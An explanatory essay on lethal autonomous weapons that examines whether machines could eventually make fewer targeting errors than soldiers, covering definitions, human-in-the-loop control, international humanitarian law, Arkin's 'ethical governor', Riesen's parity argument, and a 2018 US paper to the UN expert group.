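# Will automated weapons make fewer errors than humans, and could partial safety gains bring them into use too early?

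## Automated weapons, their errors and the two arguments

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or to find and attack enemy radars. Machine learning, in which software learns its rules from examples, has widened the range of things such a weapon might recognise and attack. Governments, engineers and humanitarian organisations disagree about how far armies should go in using it, and much of that disagreement is about error. Some roboticists, strategists and governments expect automated weapons to eventually make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and see this as a reason to use them. Critics worry about the period before then, when a weapon has become safer but is still not safe, and a government may judge it good enough to use.

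States are already making decisions that depend on these questions. On September 30, 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems across the US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although a number of news reports have said it does, according to Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years, gave an expert group two years to develop an international instrument. They left open whether it will be binding, which the International Committee of the Red Cross called a missed opportunity, as News' *UN sees progress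 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The Committee wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

### Types of system

The term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, a problem raised in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the machine or an operator chooses the target. A weapon is autonomous if it can choose its target after activation, and semi-autonomous if an operator has already chosen the target or a specific group of targets, however much of the tracking, timing and steering the weapon does itself.

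Israel's Harpy, a drone in service since around 1990, is an early autonomous weapon by this definition. It detects enemy radar emissions and destroys the emitter. People decide to launch it, and the drone finds the particular radar to attack.

A guided munition steers towards a target that a person has chosen. Operators flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small drone with a warhead, by remote control until the final dive. Its guidance then took over and could follow the chosen target even without a data link. A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted aircraft such as the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper and decides when it fires, so having no one on board does not make it autonomous.

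A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action. It does not fire weapons, and a person formally makes the decision. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Project Maven, an American programme, among deployed command and targeting tools.

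The boundaries between these categories are blurred. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics think the US definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The directive answers this objection only by stipulating that mines are excluded and that a homing missile is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile therefore comes closer to counting as autonomous as the area it searches grows. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a case in which a commander sends a drone swarm against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

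CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* treats decision-support software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system, regardless of what delivers the explosive. It also notes that a White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with a further review every year, so the American definitions may change.

### Human control

People in this field describe human control by the person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the machine attacks only after a person approves. A human on the loop watches the machine act and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks without human approval or supervision. The first arrangement roughly corresponds to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and the second roughly corresponds to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

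The Phalanx, a US naval gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, is the standard example of a weapon that acts too fast for a person to approve each shot. The usual recent example of an out-of-the-loop weapon is Russia's V2U, a drone that can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets where jamming has cut its radio link. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U as autonomous in 2025, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and is not a neutral source. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 has disputed a similar description of its drone's use in Libya.

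How much control a human has over an automated weapon depends on orders as well as engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The hardware could support either arrangement. An error rate measured with a human in the loop reflects the combined performance of the person and the machine, so it may not apply to the same drone working alone.

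Control is also different from judgment. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), submitted to the UN expert group, describes an operator who controls every part of a weapon but only presses a button, by reflex, to approve whatever strike it recommends. Such a person exercises little or no judgment over the use of force. US officials concluded that judgment is what matters, and US policy accordingly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a human can meet this requirement by assessing the environment and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The button-pressing operator also illustrates a risk of decision-support systems. If people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it (psychologists call this automation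 bias), a human in the loop may catch few of its errors.

### Errors and legal duties

A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that should not have been attacked, such as a civilian or a friendly aircraft. A missed target is a lawful target that the soldier or system fails to recognise or engage. Missed targets get less attention in public debate, but a missed tank or missile can go on to kill people.

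With a given sensor and software, reducing wrongful engagements usually increases missed targets, and vice versa. Suppose a weapon fires only when its software rates an object at least 90 per cent likely to be a tank. Raising that threshold to 99 per cent would make the weapon hit fewer buses but let more tanks through. A weapon that never fired would avoid all wrongful engagements but have no military use. The Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off in its definition of failure, where "minimizing" the risk means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives.

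The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" is narrower than wrongful engagement in one respect, because it covers only results that the commander or operator did not intend. If an officer mistakes a wedding party for a militia column and the missile lands where he sent it, the attack is wrongful but does not count as unintended. A count of unintended engagements could therefore leave out many of the human errors with which the machine's record has to be compared.

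International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on attackers, all set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977).

- **Distinction.** Attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are off limits unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality.** Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage expected.
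- **Precaution.** Take constant care to spare civilians. This includes checking the target as far as is feasible, choosing means and methods that limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong or the harm excessive.

Errors and breaches of these duties overlap, but they are not the same. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is a wrongful engagement but does not breach the duty of distinction, which protects civilians. A strike that kills civilians may be lawful if the attacker foresaw the deaths and they were proportionate. An attacker who makes an honest mistake after taking every feasible precaution may also have broken no rule.

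In the American view, the weapon does not have to make legal assessments itself. A commander can confine it to an area that is wholly a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, or have it respond only to a signal that civilian objects do not emit, such as certain radar frequencies. These limits work well for distinction when the target has a distinctive signature. They help less with proportionality, because the number of civilians near a radar can change between launch and impact.

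### The two arguments

Both arguments compare a machine's error rate with a human baseline, the error rate of the people it would replace when they use their usual equipment. Parity is the point at which the two rates are equal on a stated task. Each step below ends with the name of the section that examines it.

The first argument is the case for automation:

1. People in war make many errors. (*Measured errors of soldiers and of machines*)
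2. Machines lack some of the causes of those errors, such as fear, anger and fatigue. (*Arkin's case that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers*, on the work of the roboticist Ronald Arkin)
3. Machines keep improving. (*The US government's 2018 case that automation can spare civilians*, and again *Measured errors of soldiers and of machines*)
4. So machines will pass parity. (*Geist and Lohn on nuclear decisions*, for a forecast of this kind, and *What "less error-prone than humans" means and how it could be shown*)
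5. So governments should permit their use, or even require it. (*What standard a weapon should meet before it is used*)

Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps. Steps 2 and 3 give reasons to expect the machine's error rate to fall, but it could keep falling without ever reaching the human rate. For example, a machine's error rate could fall from 20 per cent of engagements to 13, then 9.5, then 7.75, each time halving its distance from 6 per cent. The machine would keep improving but never reach a human rate of 5 per cent. The argument must also show that the machine's error rate has a floor below the human rate, which may itself be falling as soldiers get better sights and software.

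Machines also make errors from causes that affect soldiers much less or not at all. Simmons-Edler and colleagues stress brittleness, a rapid loss of performance outside training conditions, sometimes because of differences that a person would think irrelevant. In one of their scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Whether such faults outweigh the advantage of having no fear or fatigue is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between shooting down missiles over open sea and picking out gunmen in a town.

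Step 5 adds a moral claim. American officials made a cautious version of it in 2018, saying that if using a new technology advances the protection of civilians, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining. The duty of precaution can support the stronger claim that governments should *require* automation, because an attacker who must choose means that limit civilian harm has a reason to choose the more accurate weapon. But parity only means that the weapons err no more often than soldiers do. Someone who finds soldiers' error rates intolerable, or who objects to machines killing people at any error rate, will not accept the step.

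The second argument is about timing:

1. Governments decide on deployment before anyone has shown parity. (*Cases that test the fear of early deployment*)
2. Each partial safety gain, meaning an improvement that lowers a system's error rate but leaves substantial risk, makes use more attractive. (*How partial safety gains could lead to deployment too early*)
3. So improvement can bring forward the use of systems that still carry substantial risk. (Both of those sections)

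There is some recent, indirect evidence for the first premise. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials on four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six had identified risks in operational use, but this is harder to interpret because careful teams are expected to find risks. The sample is tiny, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

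In a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems in September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and told approving officials to grant interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Manageable risk is a lower standard than parity with humans, though it may be reasonable when drones are attacking a base. The memorandum also covers counter-drone equipment in general, much of which is not autonomous. Rivalry between states would add to the pressure to deploy early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists races among the conditions that push AI developers to deploy before adequate safety testing, though it is a general survey, not a study of arms procurement.

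The second premise is weaker on its own than it looks, because a safer weapon *ought* to be more attractive than a dangerous one. If a government would have deployed the weapon anyway, the improvement saves lives. The argument applies only where the safety gain leads the government to deploy the weapon and its standard for "good enough" still allows unacceptable harm.

Both arguments can be sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers make 5 wrongful engagements in every 100, and that four successive versions of a machine make 20, 12, 8 and 4. The government rejects the first two versions but accepts the third, because it makes less than half as many errors as the first and keeps the government's own troops out of danger. The advocates of automation were right that machines would eventually make fewer errors than soldiers, but the critics were also right that a machine would be adopted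 before it reached that point. The dispute is partly over how long the third version stays in service and how many people it kills in that time.

Deployment can also be premature when nobody has measured how well a weapon performs. If the government had fielded the fourth version without first comparing its performance with soldiers' in tests, it would have been lucky that the figure was 4 and not 12, because nobody could have known this in advance.

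The two arguments do differ on what states should agree to now. In 2018, American officials argued against new international standards for human-machine interaction, saying that technical progress might make them obsolete soon after adoption. They also pointed out that a weapon too indiscriminate to build today might one day spare more civilians than the alternatives. That is a reason not to ban the fourth version, but the Red Cross's proposed restrictions address the weapons that states might field in the meantime.

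## Arkin's case that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the main source of the claim that machines lack some of the causes of human error. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he conceded that robots would never behave perfectly in battle, but he was convinced that they could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a later paper on the same side, ranks his case for moral gains from autonomous weapons as by far the most compelling.

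### Six reasons to expect better conduct

Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car holds a family or a bomb may fire because waiting could get him killed. A commander can order a robot to wait and risk only the robot. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Arkin described this as replacing "shoot first, ask questions later" with "first do no harm". This is probably his best reason, because it removes a motive for firing at an uncertain target and does not depend on machines having good judgment. But a remotely controlled robot offers the same advantage, since its operator is also out of danger. Arkin worries that the distance in remote control detaches people from the consequences of what they do, which he calls "numbed killing".

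Two of Arkin's reasons concern human psychology. Engineers can build robots without the fear, anger and frustration that lead soldiers to commit crimes. Robots also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit a story they already believe. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, though he presents scenario fulfilment as only part of the explanation. This second reason is weaker than the first, because software trained on examples may similarly fit an unfamiliar object into a familiar category with high confidence.

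The other three reasons are that robots could have better sensors (such as radar that penetrates walls), combine information from many sources faster, and report misconduct. Arkin suggests that a robot working in a team with soldiers could record what everyone did, and that its presence alone might deter crimes. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, share this hope, but they also note that a squad could lose cohesion if a robot reports everything the soldiers do.

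An army could get most of these benefits without letting a robot choose targets. It could give the radar to soldiers, combine the information in a decision-support system and put the cameras on an unarmed vehicle. The reasons that favour autonomy itself are that a robot has no emotions, is not prone to scenario fulfilment and can act quickly when a person has no time to decide.

### The survey of US troops in Iraq

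Arkin needed to show that soldiers' conduct leaves room for improvement, and his main recent evidence was a survey of US troops in Iraq, published in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Army teams had run such surveys since 2003, but this was the first to include questions about battlefield ethics, as the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* explains. Arkin's summary includes these results:

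| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

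About 10 per cent of the troops admitted mistreating non-combatants by damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it was not necessary. Seventeen per cent thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as those with low levels to report mistreating people, which fits Arkin's claim about emotion.

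These figures may understate misconduct, because troops may hide it even in an anonymous survey. Respondents also had to judge for themselves what was necessary. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) explain that the phrase "when it was not necessary" was deliberately subjective, to encourage honesty. A soldier who thought a kick was necessary could truthfully leave it out.

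The published numbers also differ slightly, so they are best treated as approximate. Warner and colleagues report that 44 per cent of soldiers in the 2006 survey would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55 per cent. They also report that 13 per cent of soldiers damaged property unnecessarily, which is higher than Arkin's 10 per cent for damage and violence combined, although his figure includes Marines.

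A bigger problem for the comparison with machines is that the survey covered misconduct and attitudes, and nobody asked the troops how often they had shot the wrong person. A soldier who would never kick a prisoner may still mistake a farmer for a gunman. The survey therefore gives no rate of wrongful engagement to compare with a robot's (the search for one is in *Measured errors of soldiers and of machines*). Arkin also cites an older study of Vietnam veterans, in which all of the men who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. That figure is not an error rate either, because it combines witnesses with participants.

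Arkin concluded that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained". Warner and colleagues have evidence that training helps. After the surveys, officers and sergeants in an American division in Iraq led their soldiers in 60 to 90 minutes of discussion based on clips from war films. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant rose from 42 to 64 per cent. Reports of hitting or kicking people fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but this could have been chance.

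The study had no untrained control group, and soldiers may simply have learned which answers their officers wanted. Even so, the result suggests that an army can improve its soldiers' conduct quickly and at little cost. Arkin's robots would have to outperform well-trained soldiers, since an army could improve its training instead of deploying robots.

### How the ethical governor would work

Arkin proposes making a robot obey the law with software he calls an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The robot can use lethal force only if the governor allows it.

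In an invented example, an armed drone detects three trucks on a road, with an occupied farmhouse nearby and a clinic a little farther off. The drone's control software proposes to bomb the trucks, and the governor makes the following checks.

1. **Authority.** Someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need for the attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a separate prototype that deals with responsibility before the mission starts.
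2. **Identification.** The drone's software is 93 per cent certain that the trucks are an enemy convoy. The threshold for this mission is 90 per cent, so the check succeeds. Below the threshold, the drone could not fire but might move to get a better view.
3. **Prohibitions.** Each prohibition is a logical statement, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark". If any of them is true, the governor blocks the attack. Here the trucks are inside the permitted zone and none of the prohibitions applies.
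4. **Obligation.** At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. The drone has orders to attack enemy convoys, so this check succeeds too.
5. **Proportionality.** Commanders have given these trucks an importance of 2 out of 5, which allows only low civilian harm. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, a 500-pound bomb, and tries different release points. Some would damage the clinic, which is prohibited, and the others would probably kill the family in the farmhouse. It then tries a missile with a smaller blast, finds a release point with low expected harm, and permits that attack.

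After the authority check succeeds, the governor permits an attack only if the software's certainty about the target meets the threshold, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected civilian harm does not exceed the limit for a target of that importance. It repeats the checks as new information arrives. If a crowded bus stopped beside the trucks, the estimate of harm would rise, and the governor would block the attack and show the operator the reason.

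Arkin's group built a prototype and demonstrated it on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a large bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The group made up the weapon statistics and the limits on civilian harm, so the demonstrations show that the logic runs but not how often a real drone would get such decisions right.

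Some legal rules are easier to encode in logic than others. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic need not be deep because so much is explicit in many cases. That is reasonable for a ban on attacking hospitals. Proportionality is harder because it calls for judgment. The governor replaces that judgment with a table of permitted harm for each level of military importance, which somebody has to fill in beforehand without knowing who will be present during an attack.

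### Telling civilians from fighters

The governor depends heavily on the identification check. If the three trucks were carrying food aid but the software identified them as military with 93 per cent certainty, the governor would still permit the attack. The threshold is useful only if identifications made with 93 per cent certainty are correct about 93 per cent of the time, including in places unlike those where the developers tested the software. Arkin's group acknowledged accurate identification as a major assumption of the work.

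Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, has long objected to Arkin's project mainly on the grounds that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. He argues that better cameras would not be enough, because no definition of a civilian is precise enough to program. A fighter may wear ordinary clothes, and a farmer may carry a rifle. Soldiers have to understand what people are doing and why, and they often get it wrong too.

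Arkin accepts much of this as a description of present machines. In his 2010 article, he lists achieving superior target discrimination, especially between combatants and non-combatants, among the "daunting problems remaining". In IEEE Spectrum he adds the problem of recognising people who are out of the fight, for example because they have surrendered or are wounded. He replies that saying a machine cannot be built does not make it true, and points to submarines, space stations and supersonic aircraft. These examples show that engineers sometimes do what others thought impossible, but they give little reason to expect success at this task. His better reply is to limit the robots to missions where the task is easier.

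Sharkey and Arkin are closer on human control. According to *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025), Sharkey's conditions for meaningful human control include keeping the power to suspend an attack. Arkin (2015) also wants people to be able to override the robot while it is running. People could then stop some errors, if they have enough time and information to notice them and still have a radio link to the robot.

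The philosopher Ryan Tonkens replied to Arkin in 2012. He agreed that if states build lethal robots, they should program them to behave ethically, but did not think Arkin had justified building them. One gap in Arkin's argument is that a robot could behave better than today's soldiers and still be a worse choice than better-trained soldiers, or soldiers who use the same sensors. Arkin himself mentions another alternative, software that gives ethical advice to human soldiers. The software could warn a soldier about the clinic and leave the decision to him, although automation bias might lead him to follow bad advice.

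### Mercy and unlawful orders

Arkin treats emotion mostly as a cause of crimes, but it also restrains people. His own article cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of a group of American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have disputed Marshall's figures. If they are even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill. Arkin presents this reluctance as an obstacle to making people effective fighters, but it can also save the lives of enemy conscripts.

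The governor has no equivalent of pity. It blocks attacks that the rules permit but do not require. When the rules require an attack, though, it cannot spare a lawful target who is frightened, very young or obviously about to surrender. Programmers could prohibit attacks in some of these cases, but only the ones they thought of. Arkin's laboratory has also worked on an artificial form of guilt, meant to change a robot's behaviour after it violates a norm, which might prevent further wrongful killings but not the first.

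Arkin's point about self-protection can also support an argument against lethal robots. If a robot can wait, take fire and use non-lethal force without risking anyone's life, it has less need to kill, and the law forbids unnecessary harm. On this view, the features that make robots attractive are reasons to build them without lethal weapons. Supporters of lethal robots can reply that some targets, such as a gunman firing on civilians, leave no time for anything but lethal force.

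Unlawful orders are a harder case. A governor with the right prohibitions would block an attack on a hospital however angry its commander was, and pressure from comrades would not change that. This could be an improvement on human soldiers, since many of the troops in the Iraq survey would not commit to reporting a comrade for killing an innocent person. Lin and colleagues worry that a robot might also refuse a legitimate order.

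But the governor enforces whatever rules it is given. In Arkin's design, two people must authorize any change to the prohibitions that represent the laws of war. A government that wants to kill civilians could arrange this, or leave the prohibitions out. Its whole fleet would then comply, whereas a government that relies on soldiers has to find enough people willing to do the killing. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors. Soldiers like Thompson are rare, but a commander planning a massacre cannot be sure that none will be present.

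A robot would lack some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists, such as frustration and revenge. Others, such as unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count, come from the institution and could end up in a robot's rules and thresholds. Arkin also cites the belief that killing civilians will help to win the war. He says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, which may be true of the software but not of the people who give it its instructions.

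### Arkin's limits and his support for a moratorium

Arkin claims less for robots than people on both sides of the debate sometimes suggest. In 2010 he called his results very preliminary and thought it "too early to tell" whether the project would succeed. In 2015 he wrote that robots could "ultimately" perform more ethically than soldiers, and that getting there would take a medium- to long-term research programme. He also set out the circumstances in which an army might use them:

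- specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone
- high-intensity war between states and not counterinsurgency, so that robots meet fewer civilians
- work alongside soldiers and not as a replacement for them

These limits make the claim easier to believe, because a robot guarding an empty strip of land has a much simpler task than one patrolling a market. They also make his evidence less relevant, because the troops in the 2006 survey were fighting insurgents among civilians in Iraq, the kind of war in which Arkin would not use the robots. Clearing rooms also fits poorly on the list, because families may be hiding in them.

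For now, Arkin opposes a permanent ban because he thinks it would rule out a possible way of saving civilians. He compares autonomous weapons to precision-guided bombs, whose use in cities Human Rights Watch has described as a moral imperative. But in 2015 he supported a moratorium on development and deployment until robots can protect civilians better than soldiers do, and he would accept a ban if that proved impossible. It is unclear how research could continue under a moratorium on development, and he doubted that states would agree to one.

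Arkin supports a moratorium, so he would not field a weapon just because it had become somewhat safer. He also warned fellow researchers that if their work has any value, someone will eventually use it in a military system. His own experience suggests that researchers may have little say in when this happens. When Hyman, a technology journalist, asked him whether the Pentagon planned to use the governor, Arkin said that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback". Lin and colleagues saw pressure towards early use in the US Congress's deadlines, which required a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. They feared that a rush would produce early robots with inadequate design and programming, whose mistakes could kill people.

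### Riesen's defence of weapons that only match humans

The philosopher Erich Riesen argues for autonomous weapons even if they perform no better than people. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), he starts from Bradley Strawser's argument for remotely piloted drones. Strawser held that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, so it should use drones if they do the job as well as crewed aircraft. Riesen extends the principle to psychological harm, such as post-traumatic stress, and to the moral burden of having killed someone wrongly, both of which drone pilots still face even though they are physically safe.

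For Riesen, an autonomous weapon is good enough once it matches the average performance of weapons with a human in the loop in following the laws of war. A state would then have strong moral reasons to use it, because civilians would be no worse off and fewer of its own people would have to make decisions about killing. He expects blame for mistakes to be shared among designers, testers and regulators, and thinks that this is better than leaving it with a young soldier. (*What standard a weapon should meet before it is used* takes up responsibility.)

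Riesen also argues that robots could reduce harm to people on the other side. Since losing a robot costs only money, an army can require it to be more certain of its target, accept less civilian harm and use non-lethal force more often. He cites John Canning's proposal for a machine that would target weapons rather than the people holding them. Riesen admits that this argument applies equally to remotely controlled vehicles. As with Arkin's point about self-protection, the benefit comes from having nobody on board.

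Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres go further, arguing that sufficiently sophisticated autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war. Riesen more modestly opposes a ban at present and supports continued research, but leaves open whether states should use the weapons, all things considered. He responds to the objection that machines lack moral judgment by arguing that they do not need it, because people can decide beforehand what counts as surrender or how much civilian harm is acceptable. He holds that testing can then establish whether a machine applies those judgments reliably.

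Riesen's standard is lower than Arkin's, and most of the benefit at parity goes to the army that uses the weapon. This gives a government a reason to deploy it even if civilians gain nothing, and perhaps to judge generously whether it has reached parity. A weapon might also match drone crews on average while doing better than them in open country and much worse in towns.

Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen does not say whose laws of war the weapon should follow or how anyone would validate its reliability. The first objection is a real difficulty because states have accepted different treaties and interpret some shared rules differently, so a table of acceptable civilian harm written in one country might be unlawful in another. The second affects when to deploy. If reliability is a matter for testing, as Riesen says, his argument gives a state no reason to use a weapon before someone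 has tested it.

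## The US government's 2018 case that automation can spare civilians

Arkin and Riesen defend robots that mostly do not exist yet, while the US government based its argument on weapons and software that armed forces were already using or developing. It made the argument in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a six-page working paper (CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.4) for the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). American officials wanted other governments to encourage the technology and not "stigmatize or ban" it, because it could reduce civilian casualties.

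The US government began by arguing that armies have their own reasons to want precise weapons, because indiscriminate force wastes bombs and makes rebuilding harder. In Iraq, for example, US commanders tried to limit damage to infrastructure held by terrorist groups because people would need it after the fighting. But military and humanitarian interests overlap only partly. Taking a second look at a building protects the people inside, but it may let the target escape.

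### Five ways to reduce civilian harm

The paper lists five ways in which the technology could help.

1. **Munitions that make themselves harmless.** Anti-aircraft shells that miss have to come down somewhere, so many guns fire rounds that destroy themselves in flight. The idea is old. A 1907 treaty already called for naval mines and torpedoes that become harmless once they have served their purpose.
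2. **Better awareness of civilians.** Surveillance aircraft record more video than analysts can watch. Project Maven, the American programme mentioned earlier, uses software to pick out objects of interest, so analysts can search more footage. A commander might then learn of a hospital or a family that he would otherwise have missed.
3. **Better estimates of a strike's effects.** Planners use software to predict the damage around a target, and estimates that once took hours or days now take minutes. If the estimate is bad, they can change the weapon, the aim point or the angle of attack.
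4. **Automated targeting.** During the Vietnam War, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge, part of a supply line, with hundreds of sorties and bombs over seven years. A handful of new laser-guided bombs finally destroyed it. Accurate weapons also allow smaller warheads, which endanger fewer people nearby.
5. **Less need to return fire at once.** Troops under attack have little time to check who else is near the enemy. The Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar system (C-RAM), a land-based version of the Phalanx gun, shoots down incoming rounds and so gives them time to consider a response.

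The last of these resembles Arkin's point about self-protection, and the American officials also suggested sending robots ahead of patrols.

### Hitting the chosen point and choosing the right target

The US officials drew on "existing State practice" and wrote mostly about what the technology "can" or "could" do. Their firmest empirical statement was that "smart" weapons have been shown to reduce the risk to civilians, which compares weapons with other weapons rather than with people. They did not say that machines already make fewer errors than people or forecast when they would.

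In many of the examples, a person chooses the target and the machine improves the aim. The Americans who bombed the Thanh Hoa bridge knew what and where it was but kept missing. The AIM-120 air-to-air missile can switch on its own radar after launch to find the aircraft the pilot meant to hit. These weapons solve a problem of precision, which is how close the weapon lands to the chosen point. Correct identification, which means choosing a lawful target, is a separate problem.

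In an invented example, an air force selects 100 buildings as military targets, but 10 are family homes. It bombs each building until one bomb hits and destroys it. Unguided bombs take 20 attempts per building, so 1,900 miss. Guided bombs take 2 attempts, so only 100 miss. Guidance prevents 1,800 misses and probably saves many lives, but the air force still destroys 10 family homes, so its rate of wrongful engagement is 10 per cent in both cases.

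The USS Vincennes is a real example. Its missiles hit the aircraft that the crew had chosen, but that aircraft was an airliner.

More precise weapons are not necessarily better at identifying targets, because hitting a target and identifying it require different information. A guided bomb steers towards a reference, such as a laser spot or a set of coordinates, which contains no information about who is there. To identify a target, a soldier or a machine may have to tell fighters from civilians, and Sharkey expects machines to fail at this. Engineers can measure on a test range how many metres a bomb misses by, but identification errors are hard to count because sometimes nobody learns, even after an attack, whether the dead were fighters.

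Better sensors can help with both tasks. A sharper infrared image may steer a missile more accurately and also reveal that a supposed tank is a tractor. The American officials acknowledged that commanders sometimes mistake civilians for combatants in good faith, which makes Project Maven relevant too. But using Maven's software to search more video helps only if the software recognises what the video shows, and the officials gave no results for it, such as how often the software and the analysts each missed civilians the other had found.

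### Examples that leave some of the choice to the weapon

In some of the American examples, a machine does choose the targets. The clearest example is the CBU-105, or Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that releases smaller munitions. An aircrew decides where to drop it, and each munition uses its sensors to find a tank or armoured vehicle to attack. Whether the CBU-105 counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition probably depends on whether the crew has already chosen a particular column of tanks.

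The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes a similar weapon that delegates heard about, an anti-tank artillery system that carries two munitions. Each munition uses heat and radar sensors to scan an area 200 metres across, attacks a target if it detects one, and otherwise destroys itself. People choose only the target area and cannot call off the attack after release. The system had been in service for 15 years and had passed legal reviews in two countries.

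These weapons show that armies have long trusted machines to identify a narrow range of targets. But the American paper compares the CBU-105 with bombs that scatter unguided munitions, which is a very low standard for telling military targets from civilian ones. The paper does not compare the weapon with a pilot who looks at each vehicle before firing, or report how often its munitions attack a bus or a tractor. Even a very low error rate against tanks would reveal little about identifying people, because a fighter in ordinary clothes lacks a tank's distinctive shape and heat signature.

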